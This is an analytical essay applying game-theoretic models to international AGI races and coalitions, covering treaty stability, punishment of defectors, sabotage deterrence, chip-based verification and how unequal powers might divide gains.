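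The members of a winning AGI project would also have to prevent a second fight over who controlled the system. If the system ran entirely in one member's data centres, that member might be able to take control without a fight. The others would know this from the start and might contribute less, as the allies do in the example.

### Would the leader stay?

The state with the best chance of winning alone has the strongest reason to leave a joint project. Suppose its share in the project is worth 1. If it leaves, it wins the resulting race with probability 0.8, but the race carries a 0.3 risk of catastrophe. Let winning alone be worth U, and let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0. Leaving is then worth

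0.7 × 0.8 × U = 0.56U,

so the leader stays only if winning alone is worth no more than about 1.8 times its share. If the whole prize is 100, the leader will want at least 56 of it. An equal tenth would not come close.

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use this calculation to assess whether two major powers would keep an AI treaty. A secure processor on each AI chip would provide the guarantees, since it could verify or restrict how the owner used the chip. Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Under these assumptions, the treaty holds if the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think the chips could expose cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below that.

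The paper applies the same test to joining the treaty and suggests that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With a value of 1.5 and a risk of 10%, it narrowly wouldn't, because racing would be worth 1.08. The paper also suggests that the weaker state might have to offer concessions.

The value of 1.5 is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie say that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating to a state that valued every extra unit of territory and resources equally. To a state that was mostly content with what it had, winning would be worth little more than cooperating. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, this choice makes an enormous difference:

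| Value of winning alone, relative to the leader's share | Risk of catastrophe needed to keep the leader in |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 88% |

Treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad is also questionable. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on U in the first example would fall from 1.79 to 1.71. If catastrophe were worth −5, the limit would rise to about 4.5. A leader that considers human extinction far worse than defeat is much easier to keep in a joint project. But the project has to be safer than a race. If the project itself carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

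### What the race models assume

Much of this literature goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, a team's speed is its capability minus its precautions. The fastest team wins, and its level of precautions is the probability that it avoids catastrophe. "Enmity" runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, to 1, when losing is as bad as catastrophe.

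If all teams know each other's capability, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. If it took more, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader avoids catastrophe only 20% of the time if enmity is 1, and 40% of the time if enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 1, it avoids catastrophe 5% of the time. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, and that additional teams can make the race more dangerous.

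It therefore matters which teams form a coalition. A merger between the two strongest teams removes the leader's closest rival and lets the merged team be more cautious. But a merger between the second and third teams could make the race more dangerous by narrowing the leader's advantage. A club of middle powers that tried to catch up with the United States could have this effect, even if its members were responsible.

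A race can also start when both sides expect to lose from it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) summarises a 2025 model by Tan that shows how. Suppose AGI costs 10 to build and works safely 80% of the time. If it fails, each side suffers damage of 50, whoever built it. The winner gets the whole value of a safe AGI, say 20. On average, the winner gains 16 in benefits but loses 10 in damage and 10 in building costs, for a net loss of 4. The loser has an expected loss of 10 from the damage. Each side therefore prefers winning to losing, although both would be better off if nobody built AGI.

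Kapelko calls the range of values where this happens the "Suicide Region". If the loser gets nothing, such a range exists whenever failure would be harmful and safety isn't certain. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 25. If the loser received at least a third of the value, the range would disappear, because the sides would no longer want to build before AGI was worth building. A credible promise to share the benefits could therefore prevent a dangerous race even if it didn't create a joint project.

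*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states would choose restraint if they took the dangers of a winner-take-all race seriously. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished or to steal its results. Losing control of the system would also be more dangerous, because it could defeat any army. The technology would probably have to improve too fast for researchers to develop safeguards in time. Even if the United States won, the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans.

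Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing but would rather race if its rival does. Their example assigns a payoff of 10 to each state if both show restraint and 1 to each if both race. When only one races, the printed table gives 2 to the state that showed restraint and 0 to the one that raced. That would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes the opposite, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.

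With that correction, a state should show restraint if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low only because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be at least one in two. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint.

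*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them will build AGI first, and if either accelerates, both bear an extra expected loss. Suppose the first country gets 100, the second gets 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first, rather than 50%. Accelerating alone then raises its expected payoff by 16, before subtracting the extra loss. If that loss is below 16, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, both can agree to be careful, but only if each trusts the other. If the second country gets 60 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 16 to 8.

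Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns more in the meantime. If the extra cost is 10 in the example, a fixed policy of caution has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone when the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and at least 6 more when it is 50%. It's not obvious that caution would earn more at all, since faster developers can often bring better products to market first.

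In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would pause the development of superintelligence. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused to make its system safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets from 0 to 1, depending on how much the winner can take. Unlike in Armstrong's model, a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

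Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes for two states: both pause, both race, both pause only if they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the weaker state races. Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be for each outcome. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage in capability is usually enough to win. Each is willing to pause if the other does when the harm from a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. For a state to pause while its rival races, the harm has to be about 8.9 times that value. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, these numbers fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

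If one state has a 90% chance of winning when both take equal precautions, its rival is harder to persuade to pause. The leader will pause, even if the other races, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The weaker state will keep racing until a catastrophe would be 3.7 times as bad as that, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

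This seems to contradict Aarne and Petrie, who treat the leader as the reluctant partner, but the two works involve different kinds of cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can pause and the leader will still probably win afterwards, whereas Aarne and Petrie's treaty requires the leader to give up its chance of dominating the other side. A joint AGI project is closer to the treaty, because the leader would have to share what it built. A state that would accept a pause might therefore still refuse to join a project.

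The models also disagree about the stakes:

| Model | What the loser gets | How it treats catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | no security, since the winner has a decisive military advantage | no specific probability, but more likely in a race |
| Aarne and Petrie | nothing | at least a 10% risk in a race, no worse than defeat |
| Abraham and colleagues | something, possibly nearly as much as the winner | a cost of any size if either side accelerates |
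| Roussel and colleagues | from nothing to as much as the winner | a 15% risk if the winner raced, possibly far worse than defeat |

Both Roussel and colleagues and Aarne and Petrie base their probabilities partly on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The models can show which beliefs would make a state cooperate, but not whether governments hold them. All four models have only two players, so they can't show which other states a coalition would admit.

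### Could the winner really take everything?

The case for winner-take-all rests mainly on speed. If AI systems could improve their successors, a lead of months might grow into a large gap before rivals could respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile shield with no gaps. A state with such a system could threaten others without fearing retaliation.

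The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the first state to build AGI could take everything, in a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy nuclear weapon on the first attempt, without being able to test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its warheads by other means. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

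Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that a decisive advantage is likely.

The lead might also disappear before anyone could use it. Rendall and colleagues cite *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The Soviet Union, for example, obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman add that gradual progress would probably leave no decisive winner. Other states would have time to build their own systems, or to attack once they saw they were losing. The next section covers whether they could do so in time.

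A winner-take-all outcome therefore looks doubtful between nuclear powers, though an intelligence explosion could prove that wrong. It is more plausible that a winner could take everything from states without nuclear weapons, which couldn't respond to an invasion with a nuclear strike. Those states have more to lose from being excluded from the coalition, but they also have less leverage to demand entry.

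A coalition can gain from excluding other states even if winning would give it only part of their wealth. In the earlier example of ten states with 10 each, imagine six are sure to defeat the other four but can take only some of what they have. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the six gain by excluding the four if they can take more than 17% of the losers' wealth. If the risk is 30%, they would have to take more than 64%. As the risk rises, the argument for a small club depends more on the winners being able to take nearly everything.

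Governments will act on whether they believe the first to succeed could take everything, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state might attack because it feared a rival was close to being able to disarm it, even if no AI could do that. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This coalition would be small, as Riker expected, but its purpose would be to make the contest less frightening for everyone.

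### What can the Shanghai organisation offer?

States excluded from a US-led club would look for alternatives. The most obvious is the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. By July 2026, the organisation had 29 signatories.

Through this organisation, China can offer its partners training, help with data centres and a say in common standards, as well as its companies' open-weight models. For a country that mainly wants AI for its schools, hospitals and factories, this might be nearly as good as joining an American club. But because of American export controls, China can't yet offer many of the most advanced chips.

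China proposed the organisation to spread access to AI and coordinate its governance. It is not a joint AGI project, because its members don't pool their computing power to build one system. Membership would protect nobody if the United States gained a decisive advantage. If China gained one, membership would give the others no control over the system, so they would have to rely on China's goodwill, just as America's allies would have to rely on America's.

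The organisation is therefore worth most as an outside option while the race is undecided. Suppose a small state expects Chinese technology to be worth 3 before the race ends, and thinks China has a 20% chance of winning, which would give the state a share worth 5. Its outside option is worth 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, so an American club would have to offer more than 4 to make it leave. If the state can belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does to Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, it doesn't have to choose yet.

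The organisation could also make it riskier for an American club to exclude states. Most small states wouldn't add much computing power to the Chinese side, but some could supply minerals, energy, customers or sites for data centres. In the ten-state example, the six could safely exclude the other four only because those four could not win. If excluded states helped China close the gap, the club would have a reason to admit them.

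## Could a defector be punished before it gained a decisive advantage?

A member of a joint AGI project could learn what it needed from the others, then leave and try to finish alone. In most international agreements, members can deter defection by threatening to retaliate. That threat is weak if the defector expects to gain a decisive advantage before the others can carry it out.

### How punishment sustains an agreement

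In the repeated ten-country game, the prospect of later losses could outweigh a one-time gain from cheating. The same comparison works for other payoffs. Suppose each state gets c a year while everyone complies, and a state that cheats gets d in the first year and p in every later year. If a state values next year's payoff δ times as much as this year's, it will comply as long as

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

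Slow detection makes the condition harder to meet. If the cheat gets d for T years before the others react, δᵀ replaces δ in the condition. In the ten-country game, where the right side of the condition is one half, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.71 if the others take two years to react, and to 0.87 if they take five.

The punishers also have to want to carry out the threat, so Barrett allowed only punishments that they would not prefer to abandon by forgiving the breach. Suppose two states each get 3 a year if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both raced forever after a breach, each would get 1 a year instead of 3, so the innocent state would probably forgive the breach.

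Suppose instead that the cheat has to cooperate for one year while the other state races. The innocent state gets 5 that year, so it has no reason to let the cheat off. The cheat accepts a payoff of 0 for the year because cooperation resumes afterwards. This punishment deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. A threat to race forever would deter cheating if δ were at least 1/2, provided the cheat believed the threat.

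In an AGI project, a member that cheated might have to leave its data centres idle for some months while the other members kept theirs running. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught with a secret data centre could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Either remedy works only if the state that cheated still wants to return to the agreement.

### When power is about to shift

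In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why two states may fight even though a peaceful bargain would be better for both. A state that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will have no reason to honour them later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

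Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, of which 20 arrives this year and 80 later. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 40 to B. By next year, B's chance of winning will have fallen to 10%. A can give B the whole 20 this year, but next year B could demand no more than about 8 of the remaining 80. Peace is therefore worth at most about 28 to B, so B attacks. If A could have bound itself to an equal split, each would have received 50.

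B would wait if it expected to keep at least a 25% chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power like this one underlie several apparently different causes of war. Slow shifts are less dangerous because the states can adjust their bargain as power shifts.

A decisive advantage is the extreme case, in which B has no chance of winning and A no longer has to fear punishment. In the formula for repeated dealing, the defector's later payoff p would be higher than c, so no δ up to 1 could satisfy the condition, and even a very patient state would defect. The other members, foreseeing this, would have reason to attack a suspected defector or to defect first.

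Nuclear weapons might leave the others with some power to punish a defector. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker, which is why North Korea can deter an American invasion. But a state could more credibly run that risk to protect its own territory than to recover its promised share of the income from AGI.

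### How good a chance would a defector need?

Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a state over time. Leaving is worth 30 if it succeeds before the others can act, and 5 if they stop it. If the probability of success is q, the expected value of leaving is 30q + 5(1 − q), so the state stays only if q is at most 0.2.

Harsher punishment helps less than one might expect. If the others could reduce the value of failure from 5 to 0, the limit would rise only to one third. For a defector with better prospects, they would have to make failure far worse than that:

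| Chance of success before the others act | Most that failure can be worth if the state is to stay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 50% | −10 |
| 80% | −70 |

If q is 0.5 and staying in the agreement is worth 10, the others have to threaten the defector with an outcome worth −10. If earlier detection brought q down to 0.2, the original mild penalty would be enough. Making the agreement more attractive also works well. If staying were worth 15 instead of 10, the limit on q would rise to 0.4.

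The faster AI progresses, the better detection has to be. Suppose the defector needs a year to succeed, and the others have the same chance each month of noticing and stopping it. To keep q, the chance that the defector succeeds before it is stopped, at or below 0.2, that monthly chance has to be at least 13%. If the defector needs only three months, it has to be at least 42%.

### What determines q?

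A defector's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends partly on what it takes with it. It would have its researchers and their know-how, control any chips on its own territory, and might have copies of the models. A state that left with all of this would start at least level with the remaining members.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It discusses how long a state would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break out of the agreement. A defector might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the world had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, but very little time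 if the chips still existed.

Better algorithms would shorten that time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a defector that needed 27,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. The treaty they propose would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. A joint AGI project could hardly ban such research, because its own discoveries would speed up the trend.

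The defector's chance of gaining a decisive advantage before it is punished also depends on how fast its lead grows. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In January 2026 METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. At these rates, a defector with a six-month lead would have AI that could handle tasks roughly three to four times as long as its rivals' AI could. That is a large commercial advantage, but nobody knows how much military power it would bring.

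A defector's lead could grow much faster if AI took over AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher work around the clock. If this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. A breach that went unnoticed for two months would give the defector 20 months of progress at the old pace.

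Finally, the other members have to notice the breach, agree on what they have seen and respond. Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council calling for an inspection. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would also gather its own intelligence on the other, which would help it detect a breach but might not convince anyone else.

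### Sanctions first, force as a last resort

The MIRI draft authorises the response in advance to make it credible. A member could act if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would begin with measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack.

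A member could leave the treaty only after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A state planning to race ahead would be unlikely to give notice, but the other members could treat that failure as a warning. Even after leaving, a state could face the use of force if it started building superintelligence.

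These rules are clearer than those of most treaties, but clarity doesn't make sanctions work faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Sanctions that took several years to hurt a defector would do little to stop a project that needed only months.

Precedents for using force give more reason to think a defector could be punished quickly. The draft's commentary cites Stuxnet (a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges), the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China, which do have them, would be riskier, and those are the countries most likely to have a good chance of succeeding alone.

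According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, signatories also need not enforce the ban against outsiders, although they must assist or at least not impede reasonable efforts to do so. Each government could therefore wait for another to take on the burden of enforcement.

In a separate post, MIRI answers the objection that states outside the treaty could build superintelligence anyway. Members would offer these states access to shared computing power for safe uses. If a state still refused to join, members would deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, ban imports of its AI services and, if necessary, disrupt its research. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state that couldn't replace them would gradually fall behind.

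This answer is strong for most countries if the United States, China and the main chipmaking states have joined, because an outsider would struggle to build its own chip supply chain. It's much weaker if China or the United States stays out. MIRI also concedes that members with their own computing hardware might join the race if they weren't certain they could stop an outsider.

### Threatened sabotage

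Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter a bid for dominance without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's AI project could sabotage it, and governments, knowing this, would avoid provocative projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default.

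Rivals could begin quietly, by corrupting the defector's training data or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The defector could build underground for protection, but *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that construction would take three to five times as long. Rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

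Quiet sabotage works faster than sanctions and disrupts little of the attacker's own trade, so the attacker has less reason to forgive the defector. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the strategy, adds that it is already the job of intelligence agencies and cyber forces to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

An attacker still has to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. Suppose one in twenty large projects is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies detect 90% of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. If the rival acted on every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

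Some of those mistakes might be convenient for a state that is losing the race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that such a state might accept retaliation in kind. If both sides lost their best AI projects, the leader would lose more.

Mueller also shows how hard such attacks can be against a prepared opponent. His chapter is about deterring attacks on AI projects, but a defector could use the same methods. It could hide its facilities, spread them out or threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend putting data centres in remote places to spare civilians, but a defector that wanted to make an attack look too dangerous might put them near a city.

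Analysts also disagree about whether the threats are legitimate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call them "unilateral and coercive", while AI Frontiers publishes the reply that they are self-defence. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the strategy starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. A government that doubts this claim would be reluctant to risk war over a training run.

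Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that drives states to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience could prevent a panicked attack on a harmless project, but it would also make the industry harder to stop if the United States defected.

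Members of an AGI club could use sabotage to discipline each other, but outsiders could also use it against the club. China would have much the same reason to attack a US-led club's project as it would to attack an American national project. A universal project would have fewer enemies, though each member would still need some way to stop the others from defecting.

### Spreading out the assets

Members could also reduce q by limiting what a defector could take with it. Scher and colleagues mention placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty.

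Suppose a project using all its chips would need another 12 months to finish, and progress is proportional to the number of chips. The other members have a 10% chance each month of stopping a defector.

| Share of the chips the defector controls | Months it needs to finish | Chance that it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 28% |
| 60% | 20 | 12% |
| 20% | 60 | under 1% |

With the earlier payoffs, a state that controlled every chip would leave, but one that controlled 60% would stay. The remaining members would also finish sooner if the chips were more spread out. If the defector had 60% of the chips, those members would need 30 months, ten months longer than the defector, but if it had 20%, they would need only 15.

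This protection weakens as the project nears completion. Once a model is finished, a defector needs only a copy and enough chips to run it, so members would have to guard the model as carefully as the hardware. The host countries would have to be trustworthy too, since a powerful member might pressure a small host into handing over the assets.

### Chips that enforce the terms

Members could also build the punishment into the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chips. Alternatively, every chip might need regular approval from several states to keep working. If a state defected, the others could stop approving its chips. That would be faster than sanctions and much less likely to start a war than an airstrike.

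Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report how their owners use them with chips that also block forbidden uses. Reporting lets the other states respond quickly, but by then the defector is already breaking the rules, and everyone has unrestricted chips to race with. Blocking prevents most breaches, but if one state found a way around it, that state could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Blocking could therefore raise q in the rare cases where it failed.

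A defector might tamper with chips before it left. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one chip in every thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and if someone had altered 3,000, the chance would be 95%. Inspectors would therefore probably catch a state altering enough chips for a large training run, but a thief might need to compromise only one chip to extract a finished model.

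The power to switch off chips creates its own commitment problem. If chips needed every state's approval to keep running, any one state could demand concessions from the others. If they needed only a majority's approval, two of three major powers could act together against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips without current approval fall back to a restricted mode that still allows ordinary uses, though they expect this to be difficult to build at first. Scher and colleagues think existing chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners avoid remote monitoring, so inspectors would initially have to be on site.

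### Would the others act?

Even with good evidence and effective weapons, members might hesitate to punish a state they needed or feared. Suppose punishing a defector would do them 20 units of harm and stop it half the time, while its success would do them 100 units of harm. They should punish it only if they think it has at least a 40% chance of succeeding when left alone. Waiting would probably give them stronger evidence but a lower chance of stopping it. If that chance fell to 20%, punishment would at best break even, and only if the defector were otherwise certain to succeed.

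MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) replies that a common danger can overcome dependence and mistrust. Venice traded with the Ottoman Empire and feared Spain, but joined Spain against the Ottomans in 1571. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40% of annual output, so governments can bear enormous costs when they believe their survival is at stake.

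In most of these cases, the enemy had already attacked or was an obvious military threat. MIRI expects the danger from superintelligence to become clearer over time, but the danger may not be clear enough until a defector is close to success. MIRI also accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The league between Venice and Spain lasted two years.

The comparison suits a treaty that bans superintelligence better than a joint project to build AGI. Members of a joint project would be developing the same technology as the defector, so they would have to believe it was much more dangerous in the defector's hands than in theirs. Some of the defector's allies might disagree and help it instead.

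## How could unequal powers divide the gains so that each one stays?

Members of a joint AGI project can also keep a state from leaving by giving it a larger share of the gains. A side payment is money, access, votes or anything else of value that members give a state so that it joins or stays. Carraro and Siniscalco showed that such payments do little to enlarge a coalition of identical countries. The states that might build AGI are far from identical, which greatly affects what side payments can achieve.

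### Is there enough to go round?

Side payments can hold a coalition together only if its total worth is at least the sum of what each member would get by leaving while the others carried on. Write V for the coalition's worth and oᵢ for member i's outside option. Then the test is

V ≥ o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ.

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, say a coalition has "potential internal stability" when it is worth at least as much as the sum of what each member could get by leaving alone. They call the difference the surplus. If the surplus is positive, the coalition can give each member its outside option plus a share of the surplus, so nobody gains by leaving alone. If it is negative, any division leaves at least one member with less than it could get outside. In the ten-country example, the full coalition is worth 500, but each country could get 81.5 by leaving, so keeping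 all ten would take 815.

Suppose a joint AGI project is worth a total of 100 to three powers, A, B and C. A would get 50 by leaving, B would get 25 and C would get 5. That adds up to 80, which leaves a surplus of 20.

| Power | Outside option | An equal third of everything | Outside option plus a third of the surplus | Everything in proportion to outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
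| B | 25 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| C | 5 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

If each power took a third, A would leave. Either of the last two divisions would keep all three in. Eyckmans and Finus proved that, provided each member first gets its outside option, how they split the surplus doesn't affect which coalitions are stable.

The split matters more when governments are unsure how much their outside options are worth. If the powers divide the surplus equally, A will leave if its outside option is more than 13% better than they thought. If they divide everything in proportion to outside options, each power will stay unless its outside option is more than 25% better than they thought. The proportional division is also better at preventing a joint exit. If A and B could get 90 by leaving together, they would reject the equal split, which gives them a combined 88.3, but accept the proportional one, which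 gives them 93.8.

If A's outside option rises to 70 and B's to 35, the three powers together need at least 110 to stay, but the project is worth only 100. No division can keep them all. They would have to make the project worth at least 10 more or make leaving less attractive, for instance with the penalties discussed earlier. A's outside option depends mostly on its odds of winning alone, so a breakthrough in A's own laboratories could break up the project.

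Dividing the gains according to states' outside options also gives them a reason to improve those options. Under the equal split of the surplus, a power that raises its outside option by 1 gets 0.67 more from the project. Each might therefore keep a costly national programme running as a bargaining chip. If all three raised their outside options by 7, they would together need 101 and the project would fail.

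Members might prefer to divide the gains by what each contributes. The best-known way to do this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each member the average amount it adds to the total when members join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose that with no cooperation A would get 30, B 15 and C 5, while A and B together would get 60, A and C 45, and B and C 40. The Shapley value then gives A 44.2, B 34.2 and C 21.7. But A could get 50 by leaving, because it would still benefit from the cooperation between B and C. The calculation includes what A adds to a coalition but not what A could get from one it had left, so the Shapley value can give a member reason to leave even when another division would keep everyone in.

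### When differences help

According to Finus and McGinty, economists long borrowed the Shapley value and similar rules for climate treaties, and each rule produced different stable coalitions. Eyckmans and Finus, as well as two other economists, then independently worked out divisions that start from outside options. Weikard's *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule* (2009) showed that such a division stabilises every coalition that any rule could stabilise, and that these coalitions may be large when countries are unequal. McGinty's *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (2007) simulated treaties among 20 unequal countries. In one case where cooperation was very valuable, stable coalitions achieved 72% of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 9% for identical countries. *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental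 agreements* (Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, 2006) found that well-designed payments might bring almost every country into a self-enforcing climate treaty.

The ten-country example shows how this can happen. Keep the costs equal, but suppose that one country receives 65% of the benefits of everyone's effort, another receives 30% and the other eight share the remaining 5%. Finus and McGinty's formulas then give these results:

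| Country | Payoff in the full coalition before payments | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 65% of the benefits | 600 | 226 |
| Gets 30% of the benefits | 250 | 194 |
| Each of the other eight | −44 | 6 |

The full coalition is still worth 500, but the outside options now add up to only 464. The two big beneficiaries can pay each of the others about 49 to stay and have 36 left over. The eight small countries don't expect much from free riding because they care little about the result. The largest beneficiary would lose by leaving, since the other nine would cut their effort from 10 to 3.5 each.

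If two powers stood to lose far more than anyone else from an AI catastrophe, they could similarly pay the rest to develop AI carefully. But Finus and McGinty find that when countries differ only in their costs and all benefit equally, payments can't sustain a coalition of more than three, however large those differences are.

Without payments, the countries that contribute the most also have to benefit the most. Finus and McGinty give an example with ten countries, two of which receive 84% of the benefits and can also contribute far more cheaply than the rest. All ten stay without payments, and their total payoff is 51% higher than with no agreement.

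Payments may also help with goods whose quality depends on the member that does the least. Caparrós and Finus (2016) study these "weakest-link" goods, such as the control of money laundering, and find that payments among unequal countries can stabilise even a coalition of all of them. Protecting a shared AI model from theft is much the same, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Richer members could therefore benefit from paying for a poorer member's security.

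Payments enlarge the coalition but add very little to total welfare in *International Environmental Agreements* (2018), a study of two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them.

Coalitions are easier to hold together when they harm outsiders. In that case, Weikard found that the full coalition is the only stable one if members divide its worth in this way. A state that leaves faces a united group, so it does worse than it would if every state were on its own. The states' outside options therefore add up to less than the states would get in total without cooperation. If merging never makes the merging states worse off in total, the full coalition is worth at least that total, so it can give every state more than it would get by leaving.

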